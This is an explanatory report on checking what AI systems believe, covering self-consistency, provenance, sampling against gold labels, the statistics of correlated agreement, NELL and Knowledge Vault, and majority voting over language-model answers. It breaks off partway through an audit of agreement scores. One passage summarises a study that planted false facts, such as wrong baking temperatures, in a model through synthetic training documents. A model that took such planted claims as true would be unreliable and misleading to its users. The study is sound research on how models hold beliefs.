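# Self-consistency and provenance methods for checking the beliefs of AI systems

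## What is being checked, and when agreement is evidence

In this report, a belief is any statement that an AI system stores, asserts or acts on as true. Some programs read web pages and store what they find as database entries. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, make factual claims when they answer questions. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks for a user, keep notes and act on them later. A system does not need to be conscious to have beliefs in this sense.

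Most of these beliefs are derived, meaning that the system inferred them from other beliefs rather than taking them from a source. Nobody can read millions of derived statements one at a time, so researchers and engineers rely on three checks. They test whether separate routes lead to the same statement, record what each statement is based on, and compare a sample of statements with reference answers.

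### What counts as a belief

A stored record is the easiest kind of belief to find. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2025 paper on language agents, treats the beliefs of such agents as sentences in plain English. On this view, one can learn what an agent believes by reading the file where those sentences are stored.

A bare language model has no such file, but we can ask it questions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a statement if it consistently gives that statement, or text that fits it, when asked directly.

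Direct questions can mislead, though. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in an open language model, including that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). When they planted a fact only through written instructions, the model used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Training on synthetic documents written as if the fact were true worked better, and the model kept most of those beliefs through a debate with a second model. Even so, a model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity applied the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

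Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for a marker of truth inside the model. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a sentence). Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements: the marker should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subject areas, and the model should use it in choosing what to write.

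A compromise is to infer the belief from behaviour without trusting any single answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening for kidney disease. They used the answers to some prompts to estimate a single hidden number for each case, the degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the answers to the other prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. So "belief" is a useful term for strong models, at least when the unknown is a yes-or-no fact.

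*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed theory behind any of this. Checking is possible under all of these readings because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out, the standard of correctness for a belief is truth, and a false belief is defective for that reason alone.

### Three checks on one pharmacy

Suppose a phone assistant tells its owner that the pharmacy on Mill Street opens on Sundays. The assistant inferred this from two statements it had stored, that the pharmacy belongs to a chain called Harbour and that Harbour branches open on Sundays. No page it read contained the conclusion itself.

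One way to test the belief is to arrive at it again by another route. A route can be a document, an extraction program, a second model or a fresh line of reasoning by the same model. If a map service, a neighbourhood directory and the pharmacy's own page all give Sunday hours, the routes converge. A cheaper version stays inside one system and looks for self-consistency. The owner can ask the assistant the same question ten times and count the answers, or ask whether the pharmacy *closes* on Sundays and see whether the "yes" becomes a "no". (A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other.)

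Provenance is the record of a belief's source, the step that produced it and the beliefs it depends on. For Mill Street, the record would hold the two stored sentences, the page each came from and the date the assistant read that page. If Harbour later drops Sunday opening, a program can follow the record from the chain's policy to every branch and withdraw any belief that has lost its support. This is the core of a technique called truth maintenance.

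A tester can also check the assistant's pharmacy entries directly by drawing a random sample, phoning each shop and writing down the answer. Answers that a tester accepts as correct for the purpose of measurement are called gold labels. Comparing the sampled entries with these labels gives an estimated error rate for the whole list, but it doesn't show whether the Mill Street entry is correct unless Mill Street was in the sample.

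### From phone calls to numbers

Precision is the share of asserted beliefs that are true, among those the tester could judge. Suppose the tester phones 50 pharmacies that the assistant lists as open on Sundays and gets a clear answer from 40. If 36 of those confirm that they open on Sundays, precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%. This calculation leaves out the ten pharmacies that never picked up, and a precision figure means little without the number of cases it excludes.

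Recall is the share of the true items that the system includes. If the tester also knows of 12 Sunday pharmacies that are absent from the list, the assistant has listed 36 of the 48 confirmed ones, a recall of 75%. Asserting only what it is surest of usually raises a system's precision and lowers its recall.

Many systems attach a confidence to each belief. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of beliefs that turn out to be correct. If a system marks 20 beliefs as 80% certain and 16 turn out to be correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 12 do, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

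AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) concerns only the ordering of the scores. It is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose three correct entries have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong entry, and the correct one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.83 and change the calibration completely, so a good AUROC is no promise that "80% certain" means 80%. (The ordering figure that Smolin and Wilder report is a generalised AUROC, which also works for answers other than yes or no.)

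### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the odds that the Mill Street pharmacy opens on Sundays start at 1 to 1. Each route produces a "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A "yes" is then four times as likely when the claim is true, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If three independent routes all produce a "yes", the odds are multiplied by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%.

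Routes are independent in this calculation if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, the answer from one does not change the probability of any answer from another. Good independent routes will still agree often, because they all track the same fact, but an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

Now allow a 30% chance that all the routes copied one source. In that case three affirmations are exactly as likely as one, because there was only ever one. The ratio becomes

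$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8^3 + 0.3 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.2^3 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.5984}{0.0656} \approx 9.1$$

or about 9 to 1, which is 90%. The bottom line of the fraction is the chance that three routes affirm a false claim, and copying supplies 0.06 of the 0.0656. When three such routes agree on something false, then, it is nearly always because they share a source.

More routes do not help for long:

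| Routes, all affirming | Probability that the claim is true, if the routes are surely independent | The same, with a 30% prior chance of copying | Probability that the routes copied, given their agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 39% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90.1% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 84.0% | 80% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 80.5% | 97% |

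If the routes might be copies of a single source, confidence in the claim peaks when three routes agree, then falls towards 80%, the value for a single route, as more agree. Ten independent routes would all affirm a true claim only 11% of the time, because each has a one-in-five chance of missing it. Ten copies of a single source would all affirm it 80% of the time. Unanimity among ten routes is therefore better evidence of copying than of anything about the pharmacy.

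If nine routes affirm and one denies, they cannot all have copied the same source, and the odds rise to 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. The figure is that high only because the calculation assumes that either all the routes copy or none do. In practice, nine may copy while the tenth does not. Still, one denial does raise the odds, because independent routes normally produce some disagreement.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out this effect for several cases of hidden shared failure. In one, a laboratory tests for a trace element to decide whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and the test errs 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element to its clay, and such a pot tests positive 90% of the time whatever its origin. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positive results in a row and then falls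 towards 50%. Confidence stays above 50% in the pharmacy example because the copied source still carries some information, whereas the test reveals nothing about the origin of a contaminated pot.

Their police line-up example is more troubling because the assumed failure rates are so low. The witness error rates come from a published experiment. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously identify the suspect. If one in 10,000 line-ups is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge condemned him, and Gunn and colleagues find statistical sense in this rule too.

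Another of their examples is closer to sampling one model many times. Cryptographic software checks that a number is prime by repeating a randomised test, each run of which wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. In theory, 64 runs reduce the risk of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But every run uses the same copy of the code in the same memory, and a single flipped bit there can make the program accept any number. They estimate that after a month of operation, this possibility alone makes the risk about 2⁸⁰ times larger than the theoretical figure, and further runs cannot reduce that risk.

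AI systems share failures of this kind. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much evidence as two independent votes.

Even when routes are independent, their agreement supports a claim only if they are more likely to affirm it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a directory lists a random 80% of shops as "open on Sundays", regardless of their actual hours. It affirms the claim with probability 0.8 whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1, and a hundred such directories in full agreement leave the odds at 1 to 1. If routes are more likely to affirm a claim when it is false, their agreement is evidence against it. For example, if three routes each affirm a claim with probability 0.3 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, their agreement cuts even odds to 1 to 8.

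### The agreeing witnesses

Philosophers discuss the same problem in terms of testimony. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that when rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* treats this passage as the starting point of the modern debate. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so two of them are unlikely to tell the same one by accident. Agreement is therefore usually stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers than when it has only two. Three routes that all give a closing time of 4:40 had many more ways to differ than three that all give "open".

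However, the argument holds only if errors differ, and language models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Lewis held that each witness must have at least a little initial credibility, while Laurence BonJour thought independence was enough. Olsson (2002) sided with Lewis in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* and proved that if two reports are independent in the sense above, and neither alone changes the probability of the claim, then both together don't change it either. The careless directories are an example of this.

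In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson proved that no informative measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Coherence is the degree to which statements agree with or support one another. One of several formulas for it, Tomoji Shogenji's, divides the probability that all the statements are true together by the product of their separate probabilities. Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who assert the same thing, and compares two assignments of probability that make their agreement more or less coherent. For a suitable choice of how likely the witnesses are to be reliable, what they assert is more likely to be true in the less coherent case.

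One of the theorem's assumptions is that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. Huemer (2006), reviewing *Against Coherence*, objected that one witness who repeats an improbable story several times produces the same contents as several witnesses who each tell it once, though only the second case is impressive. A program that compares only the text of an AI system's answers cannot distinguish the two cases.

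In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) give a more practical defence of coherence. They grant that coherence does not guarantee truth, but propose a new measure of it that tracks truth better than the alternatives they compare it with. They argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is lacking. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lend this some support by showing that higher coherence usually goes with higher probability under almost every established measure. This seems a fair defence of coherence as a rule of thumb, but it is a weaker defence of relying on it for Mill Street, where one phone call would provide direct evidence.

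### What each check misses

Agreement between routes does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose Harbour's head office published the wrong hours, and the map service, the directory and the pharmacy's page all copied them. The three routes would agree, and the assistant would give the same answer ten times out of ten, but the answer would be wrong. A record of sources would show that the hours all came from head office.

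But a record of sources can be complete, down to the page and the date, and still lead to a page that is wrong. The record shows what the belief depends on, but someone has to use outside evidence to check whether head office is reliable about Sunday hours.

Gold labels provide that evidence, but only for the cases they cover. The tester's calls covered the pharmacies that answered and the one question the tester asked. The 90% would be the same even if every holiday entry on the list were wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a subtler version of the problem. Usable labels exist mainly for settled, unambiguous claims, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on labelled sentences to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true, and the probes were right more than 80% of the time on common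 facts. Their sentences did not include negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, which is about chance.

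## NELL and Knowledge Vault: beliefs extracted from the web by several methods

Two systems of the 2010s used all three checks together. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began running at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010, and Google described its Knowledge Vault in 2014. Both ran several programs to extract facts from the web, treated agreement between the programs as evidence, and recorded where each fact came from. Their builders then checked samples of the facts against labels from people or from an existing database.

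### How NELL promoted a candidate to a belief

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL, which started with 123 categories (cities, scientists, baked goods), 55 relations (which team plays which sport) and 10 to 15 examples of each. Four programs looked for more examples. One learned from 2 billion sentences which phrases surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X", where X is probably a city. Another found web pages that listed several known examples and took the other items on the list. A classifier sorted phrases by their form alone, so it could label a name ending in "peak" as probably a mountain. A rule learner inferred new examples of relations from stored ones, for instance that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

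The text and list programs gave each candidate a probability of $1 - 0.5^c$, where $c$ is the number of learned phrases or page templates that produced it. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief when one program gave it a probability above 0.9, which took at least four phrases or templates, or when several programs proposed it with less confidence. More than half of all promotions had support from more than one program. Carlson and colleagues wanted the errors of different programs to be uncorrelated. The formula is right only if the phrases or templates within each program also err independently, because each additional one halves the remaining doubt.

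NELL also applied coupling constraints, rules linking what it learned about one category to what it learned about others. It would not promote a member of one category to another if the two were mutually exclusive, such as athlete and city. It would not promote a relation unless both terms were at least candidates for the right categories. The constraints also produced training examples, since every known city was a negative example for the athlete category.

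After each round, the promoted beliefs became training examples for the next. In this version NELL never withdrew a belief.

In 67 days it promoted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Implied number of false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
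| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

The overall figure was 74%, though the judges accepted facts that had once been true, such as a team's former coach. With samples of 100, each estimate is uncertain by 6 to 10 percentage points, but the fall is much larger. Carlson and colleagues attributed part of the decline to NELL learning the easiest facts first, and the rest to it learning from its own mistakes and so making more.

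### Semantic drift

In semantic drift, one accepted error leads to others, until a category no longer means what it did at the start. NELL correctly believed that cookies were baked goods. Because "cookies" often fills the gap in "X are enabled in", its text program learned that phrase as a sign of baked goods and proposed "persistent cookies" as one. The classifier had learned to label phrases ending in "cookies" as baked goods, so it labeled the candidate the same way, and NELL promoted it to a belief.

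Under the promotion rule, this was a good case because two programs of different design had reached the same belief from different evidence. But both had learned from the same stored beliefs, and both had misread the same ambiguous word. The programs have more in common after each round of training on a shared store, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence in round 60 than in round 1. The constraints could not catch this error because they only detect errors that conflict with another category in the list.

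Drift varied widely between categories. Sampled precision stayed at 100% for record labels throughout the run. For card games it fell from 40% to 20% to zero across successive thirds of the run, while the number of promotions rose to 2,472 in the last third. The cause was casino spam, which led NELL to promote "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as a card game.

### What human correction did

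In the 2010 run, people reviewed only the inference rules, which took a few minutes after every tenth round. They approved 92% of the rules. They rejected, for example, a rule that any blog in the media business is a New York newspaper, to which NELL gave a probability of 0.62.

NELL kept running, and its public website later let visitors mark beliefs as wrong. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports 85,088 such corrections over 58 months. By November 2014 NELL held 89 million beliefs, 2 million of them with high confidence, so people had corrected fewer than one belief in a thousand. By then, NELL's programs could propose deleting beliefs as well as adding them.

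To see whether NELL had improved, Mitchell and colleagues restored its knowledge from ten points in its history, had each version read the same web text, and labelled about 11,000 of the resulting beliefs by hand. Precision among the ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations rose gradually to 85%, apart from a temporary early jump at round 166. That version came at the end of 67 rounds in which NELL received 31% of all its human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues think the feedback probably caused the jump, which did not last once corrections became less frequent.

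The 85% does not show that NELL's accuracy had recovered from 57% in 2010, because the earlier figure came from a random sample of all promoted beliefs and the later one covers only the highest-ranked beliefs. Some errors also lasted for years. NELL learned to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions in sports teams, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one and had no easy way to detect the error.

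Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this that a learning system can detect whether its beliefs are consistent with one another and with what it reads, but not whether they are correct. They trained NELL to become more consistent over time, but left open the conditions under which this would also make it more correct.

### Knowledge Vault: a probability for every fact

In *Knowledge Vault*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2014) extracted 1.6 billion candidate facts from the web to fill gaps in Freebase, a public database of manually verified facts. Freebase had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Each candidate fact was a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu).

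Knowledge Vault used four kinds of extractor, for running text, page layout, tables, and the machine-readable annotations that some webmasters add. The text and layout extractors learned from Freebase. To learn how pages express marriage, for example, the text extractor took married couples from Freebase, found sentences that mentioned both people, and learned the wording that connected their names.

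A separate program then combined the results. For each fact, it received each extractor's average confidence and the square root of the number of sources in which that extractor found the fact. The square root makes 100 sources count only ten times as much as one. The program learned from labelled facts how much weight to give each extractor on each predicate, since an extractor may be accurate on birthplaces but inaccurate on film credits.

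Knowledge Vault also estimated how plausible each fact was without evidence from the web, using the network of facts already in Freebase. One method learned which paths through this network predict a relation, such as that two people with a child in common are often married. A neural network learned similar regularities. Knowledge Vault then combined these estimates with the extractors' evidence and rescaled the scores on separate data, so that about 90% of the facts with a score of 0.9 were true.

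The prior raised the number of facts with a probability of at least 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million, a third of which were not in Freebase. For example, two sentences indirectly suggested that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which gave a probability of only 0.14. The prior raised this to 0.61 because Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison. The conclusion was right, but no additional source had been found for it. Such a prior favours whatever is typical, so a player who left town to study would have needed better evidence to reach the same probability.

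### Labels from an incomplete database

Nobody could label enough of the 1.6 billion facts by hand, so the team made gold labels from Freebase with a rule called the local closed-world assumption. If a triple is in Freebase, the rule labels it true. If the triple is missing but Freebase has another object for the same subject and predicate, the rule labels it false, on the assumption that Freebase lists every correct object for that pair. If Freebase has no object for the pair, the triple gets no label and is left out of the test.

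This rule works for birthplaces, since each person has only one, but not for film casts. Freebase often lists only the top five or so actors in a film that has 10 to 20. If an extractor correctly finds a sixth actor, the rule marks that fact false.

To find out how much this mattered, Dong and colleagues had people research 1,000 triples and used the 695 that they could settle. The table gives the AUROC under both sets of labels:

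| Evidence used for the ranking | Labels from Freebase | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.943 | 0.843 |
| Extractors only | 0.872 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.959 | 0.869 |

Dong and colleagues consider the drop small enough to justify the rule, which seems fair for the extractors. But the prior drops five times as much, going from clearly better than the extractors to slightly worse. A likely reason is that the prior had learned from Freebase what Freebase tends to contain and omit, and was then tested against labels from Freebase, which were therefore not independent of it.

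*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a companion study by the same team, examined individual errors. It used 12 extractors and a related fusion method. Of the facts to which that method gave a probability above 0.9, 94% were true according to the Freebase labels. The team also drew 20 facts that had a probability of 1.0 but were labeled false, and read the pages they came from. Ten were correct. Five of those were additional true answers, and the others were more specific or more general than Freebase's entry ("New York City" in place of "USA"). In one further case, Freebase was wrong. The 94% may well be too low, although 20 facts are too few to correct it reliably, and it covers only the 40% of facts that Freebase could label.

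### Were the routes independent?

In *Knowledge Vault*, the average probability of a true fact rose towards 1 as more extractors found it. The average for false facts also rose but stayed well below 0.5. These are the system's own probabilities, though, and the companion study, which measured accuracy against the Freebase labels, found a less regular pattern.

About 30% of the extracted triples were true. Accuracy was also about 30% among the three quarters of triples that came from a single extractor, and among the half that came from a single page. It generally rose with more extractors or more pages, but it fell sharply between eight extractors and nine, which Dong and colleagues attribute mainly to correlations between extractors.

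If each pairing of an extractor with a page counts as one route, triples with 100 routes were right only 60% of the time, and triples with 1,000 routes 75%. If 100 routes were independent, and each was just 10% more likely to report a true fact than a false one, together they would multiply the odds that a triple was true by almost 14,000, far more than the real routes did. At the same number of routes, triples found by at least eight extractors were on average 70% more accurate than those found by one. Support from another extractor was therefore much stronger evidence than support from another page read by the same extractor.

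The explanation is that the extractors introduced most of the errors. Of 25 false triples that the team traced, only one repeated a mistake on the page. In the other 24, an extractor had misread the page, for example by taking part of an album's title for the artist, or by linking the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel. An extractor with a systematic flaw makes the same mistake on every page that triggers it. Dong (2014), in a talk also called *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, described an extractor that had used sentences like "The county was named for Salmon P. Chase" to produce 4,878 triples in which the thing named was "The County". Of these, 99.8% were wrong. The team found this group by sorting errors by provenance, and counting supporting pages would not have exposed it.

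Dong and colleagues also tested the extractors for independence directly. If two extractors produce the sets of triples $T_1$ and $T_2$ out of a total collection $KB$, the kappa measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2| \cdot |KB| - |T_1| \cdot |T_2|}{|KB|^2 - |T_1| \cdot |T_2|}$$

Kappa is zero when two extractors overlap as much as expected by chance. With 1,000 triples in total, extractors that find 200 and 100 of them should share 20 by chance. If they share 60, kappa is 0.04. Of the 66 pairs of extractors, 53% came out as independent, 40% as negatively correlated, and only five pairs as positively correlated, very weakly.

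A low kappa doesn't show that the extractors' errors are independent, because kappa measures overlap in everything they produce, not just in their errors. An extractor for tables and one for running text share few triples because they read different material, but they can still make the same errors where their output overlaps. Dong and colleagues point out that many of the extractors used the same component for entity linkage, the step that decides which person or thing a name refers to. If that component confuses two people called George Bush, every extractor that uses it will too.

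### Separating misreadings from false pages

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried to repair this in their follow-up, *Knowledge-Based Trust*, by estimating separately whether a page states a fact and whether the fact is true. They illustrate the method with eight web pages and five extractors that look for Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages state USA, two state Kenya and two give no nationality. The extractors misread some pages and report USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times, so a simple vote is tied.

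The method first works out what each page states. Let $R$ be the chance that an extractor reports a value that is on the page, and $Q$ the chance that it reports one that is not. An extractor that reports the value adds $\ln(R/Q)$ to the score, and one that does not report it adds $\ln\frac{1-R}{1-Q}$, which is negative for a good extractor. On the first page, four extractors report USA and the score is 4.6 + 3.9 + 2.8 + 0.4 = 11.7, so the page almost certainly states it. On the sixth page, only a poor extractor reports USA. It adds 0.4, but the three better extractors that do not report USA subtract 9.8 in total, so the method treats the report as a misreading.

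Next, the method counts the pages that state each value. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the weight of the value it states by 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15. Four pages give USA a weight of 15⁴, or 50,625, and two give Kenya 225. The probabilities are then 99.5% for USA and 0.4% for Kenya. In practice, nobody knows $R$, $Q$ or the accuracy of a page beforehand, so the program starts from default values and alternates between estimating the facts and estimating the reliability of pages and extractors.

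The example resembles a real case. Dong reported in a talk that Google's extractors had extracted Obama's nationality as Kenya 2,087 times and as USA 2,481 times. One of the pages they misread was a news story about Obama and the Kenyan election.

When Dong and colleagues separated the two kinds of error on 2.8 billion extracted triples, the average squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.131 to 0.105. Setting the starting values from Freebase helped more, cutting the error to 0.063 even without the separation. Part of that gain may be circular, since Freebase also supplied most of the test labels. Still, it suggests that some outside knowledge about reliability helps more than a more sophisticated way of counting agreement.

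The method also produced trust scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Dong and colleagues checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the rest failed because the extracted facts were trivial, for example that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is. All 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

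### Pages that copy one another

Knowledge-Based Trust still treats web pages as independent. If the four pages in the Obama example had all copied one original, USA should get a weight of only 15, less than the weight for Kenya from two independent pages.

Copying is common enough to matter. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected data in 2011 from 55 stock-price sites and 38 flight-status sites, where they had expected clean data. The sites disagreed on 70% of the items. Only 70% of the correct values had a majority of sites behind them, and more than 10% were not even the most common answer. Some sites shared data with one another, and often it was the low-quality data. (The gold labels for stock prices came from a vote among five well-known financial sites, so agreement had entered the reference answers too.)

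Knowledge Vault dealt with repeated facts by counting each web domain once per fact, however many of its pages repeated it. This doesn't correct for copying between domains. *Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying as two sources taking the same part of their data, directly or through others, from a common source. It looks for copying in mistakes that two sites share, since independent sites rarely make the same mistake.

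Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, work through an example with ten sites that list the capitals of five American states. Two poor sites, each right a fifth of the time, both give "Atlantic" for New Jersey. If there are 50 possible wrong answers, the probability that they would independently give the same wrong one is 0.8 × 0.8 / 50, or about 1.3%. The shared error is roughly 49 times as likely if one site copies most of its entries from the other. With two more shared errors, each with a similar effect, the probability that the sites are independent falls from 80% to 0.004%. Two good sites in the example also agree on four capitals, but all four are correct, and the probability that these sites are independent is still 79%.

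Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are false, so the program estimates which are true, uses those estimates to look for copying, gives copied answers less weight, and repeats the process. For New York State, three sites list Albany as the capital, three list New York and three list Buffalo. After one round, the program gives New York a probability of 84% and Albany 7%. By the fifth round, it has identified the copiers and gives Albany 94%.

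Comparing every pair of sites is slow, but Li and colleagues made it 100 to 1,000 times faster. This was enough for thousands of sources, but *Knowledge-Based Trust* says that billions of pages would need more work. Extraction errors are another problem at that scale. If a single extractor misreads two pages and produces the same false value for both, a program that has only the extractors' output may conclude that one page copied the other.

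Google never put Knowledge Vault into production. One reason, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023), is that it did not reach 99% accuracy. Dong's talk gives that figure as the standard for the Knowledge Graph, the database of facts behind Google's search results. Veseli and colleagues worked on a newer approach, asking a language model for the missing facts, which knowledge bases such as GPTKB have since taken much further.

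## Majority voting over repeated answers, and an audit of 265,000 samples

NELL and Knowledge Vault ran several extraction programs to reach a fact by several routes. Asking a language model the same question again takes less work. A model normally draws each next word at random from the more probable words, so a second attempt can follow a different line of reasoning and reach a different answer. In this section, self-consistency means agreement among repeated answers to one question.

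### How the vote works

In 2022 the usual way to get a maths answer from a language model was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contained worked examples, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before it answered. It took the most probable word at every step, so each question got a single solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced that solution with a vote:

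1. Let the model choose its words with some randomness, and collect 40 separate solutions.
2. Keep the final answer of each solution and discard the reasoning.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

One of their questions is how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, if he makes the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM model took the most probable word each time, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave the correct answer, 25.

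On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own text did not help, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

Majority voting depends on correct reasoning leading to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. C. I. Lewis made the same argument about witnesses, but here all 40 answers come from one model. The random choices differ between attempts, but every attempt shares any misconception the model has.

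Wang and colleagues also noticed that on GSM8K, the winning answer was right more often when a larger share of the solutions agreed with it. They suggested using this share to estimate the model's uncertainty, and engineers have since done so widely. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists systems that use agreement to decide when to stop sampling, when to pass a question to a more expensive model and when to decline to answer.

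### What more samples change

Taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the result more likely to be the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer to a question in 60% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in the other 40%, a vote over 9 attempts is right about 73% of the time, and a vote over 41 about 90%. If the model is right in only 40% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a vote over 9 is right about 27% of the time, and a vote over 41 about 10%.

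Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give the general rule. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one, $m$ the number of possible answers and $b$ the number of attempts. If $\Delta$ is positive, then

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le (m-1)\,e^{-b\Delta^2/2}$$

and the error shrinks exponentially as $b$ grows. If a wrong answer leads by $\gamma$, the chance that the vote is *right* is at most $e^{-b\gamma^2/2}$, so it shrinks in the same way.

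A wrong answer gets the most votes fairly often. Li and Long had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B each answer every problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, nine times. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. It got at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% and 11.8% of the problems, respectively.

On harder questions, majority voting can lower the chance of a correct answer most of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models each give 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Compared with a single attempt, voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3%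 to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses.

Bahuguna also tried to use agreement between answers to decide when voting was worthwhile. If at least three quarters of eight trial answers agreed, the program accepted the answer they agreed on. Otherwise, it took a majority vote over 64 answers. Accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, which was less often than on the questions where they agreed least.

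### An audit with 53 runners

Ding's audit is much larger and directly tests agreement as a confidence score. The data came from 53 members of a graduate computer science course, whom Ding calls runners. Each runner put an assigned set of questions to two versions of a system, 50 times per question, which produced 5,300 sets of 50 answers, or 265,000 answers in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The runners' question sets overlapped, so an average of 2.5 runners put each question to the same version.

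For each set of $K = 50$ answers, Ding computed

$$C = \frac{\text{number of answers that match the majority answer}}{K}$$

and a second number, $M$, which is 1 if the majority answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. If 41 answers are "C", six are "B" and three are "A", agreement is 41/50, or 0.82. If the key is "B", then $M$ is 0, despite the high agreement.

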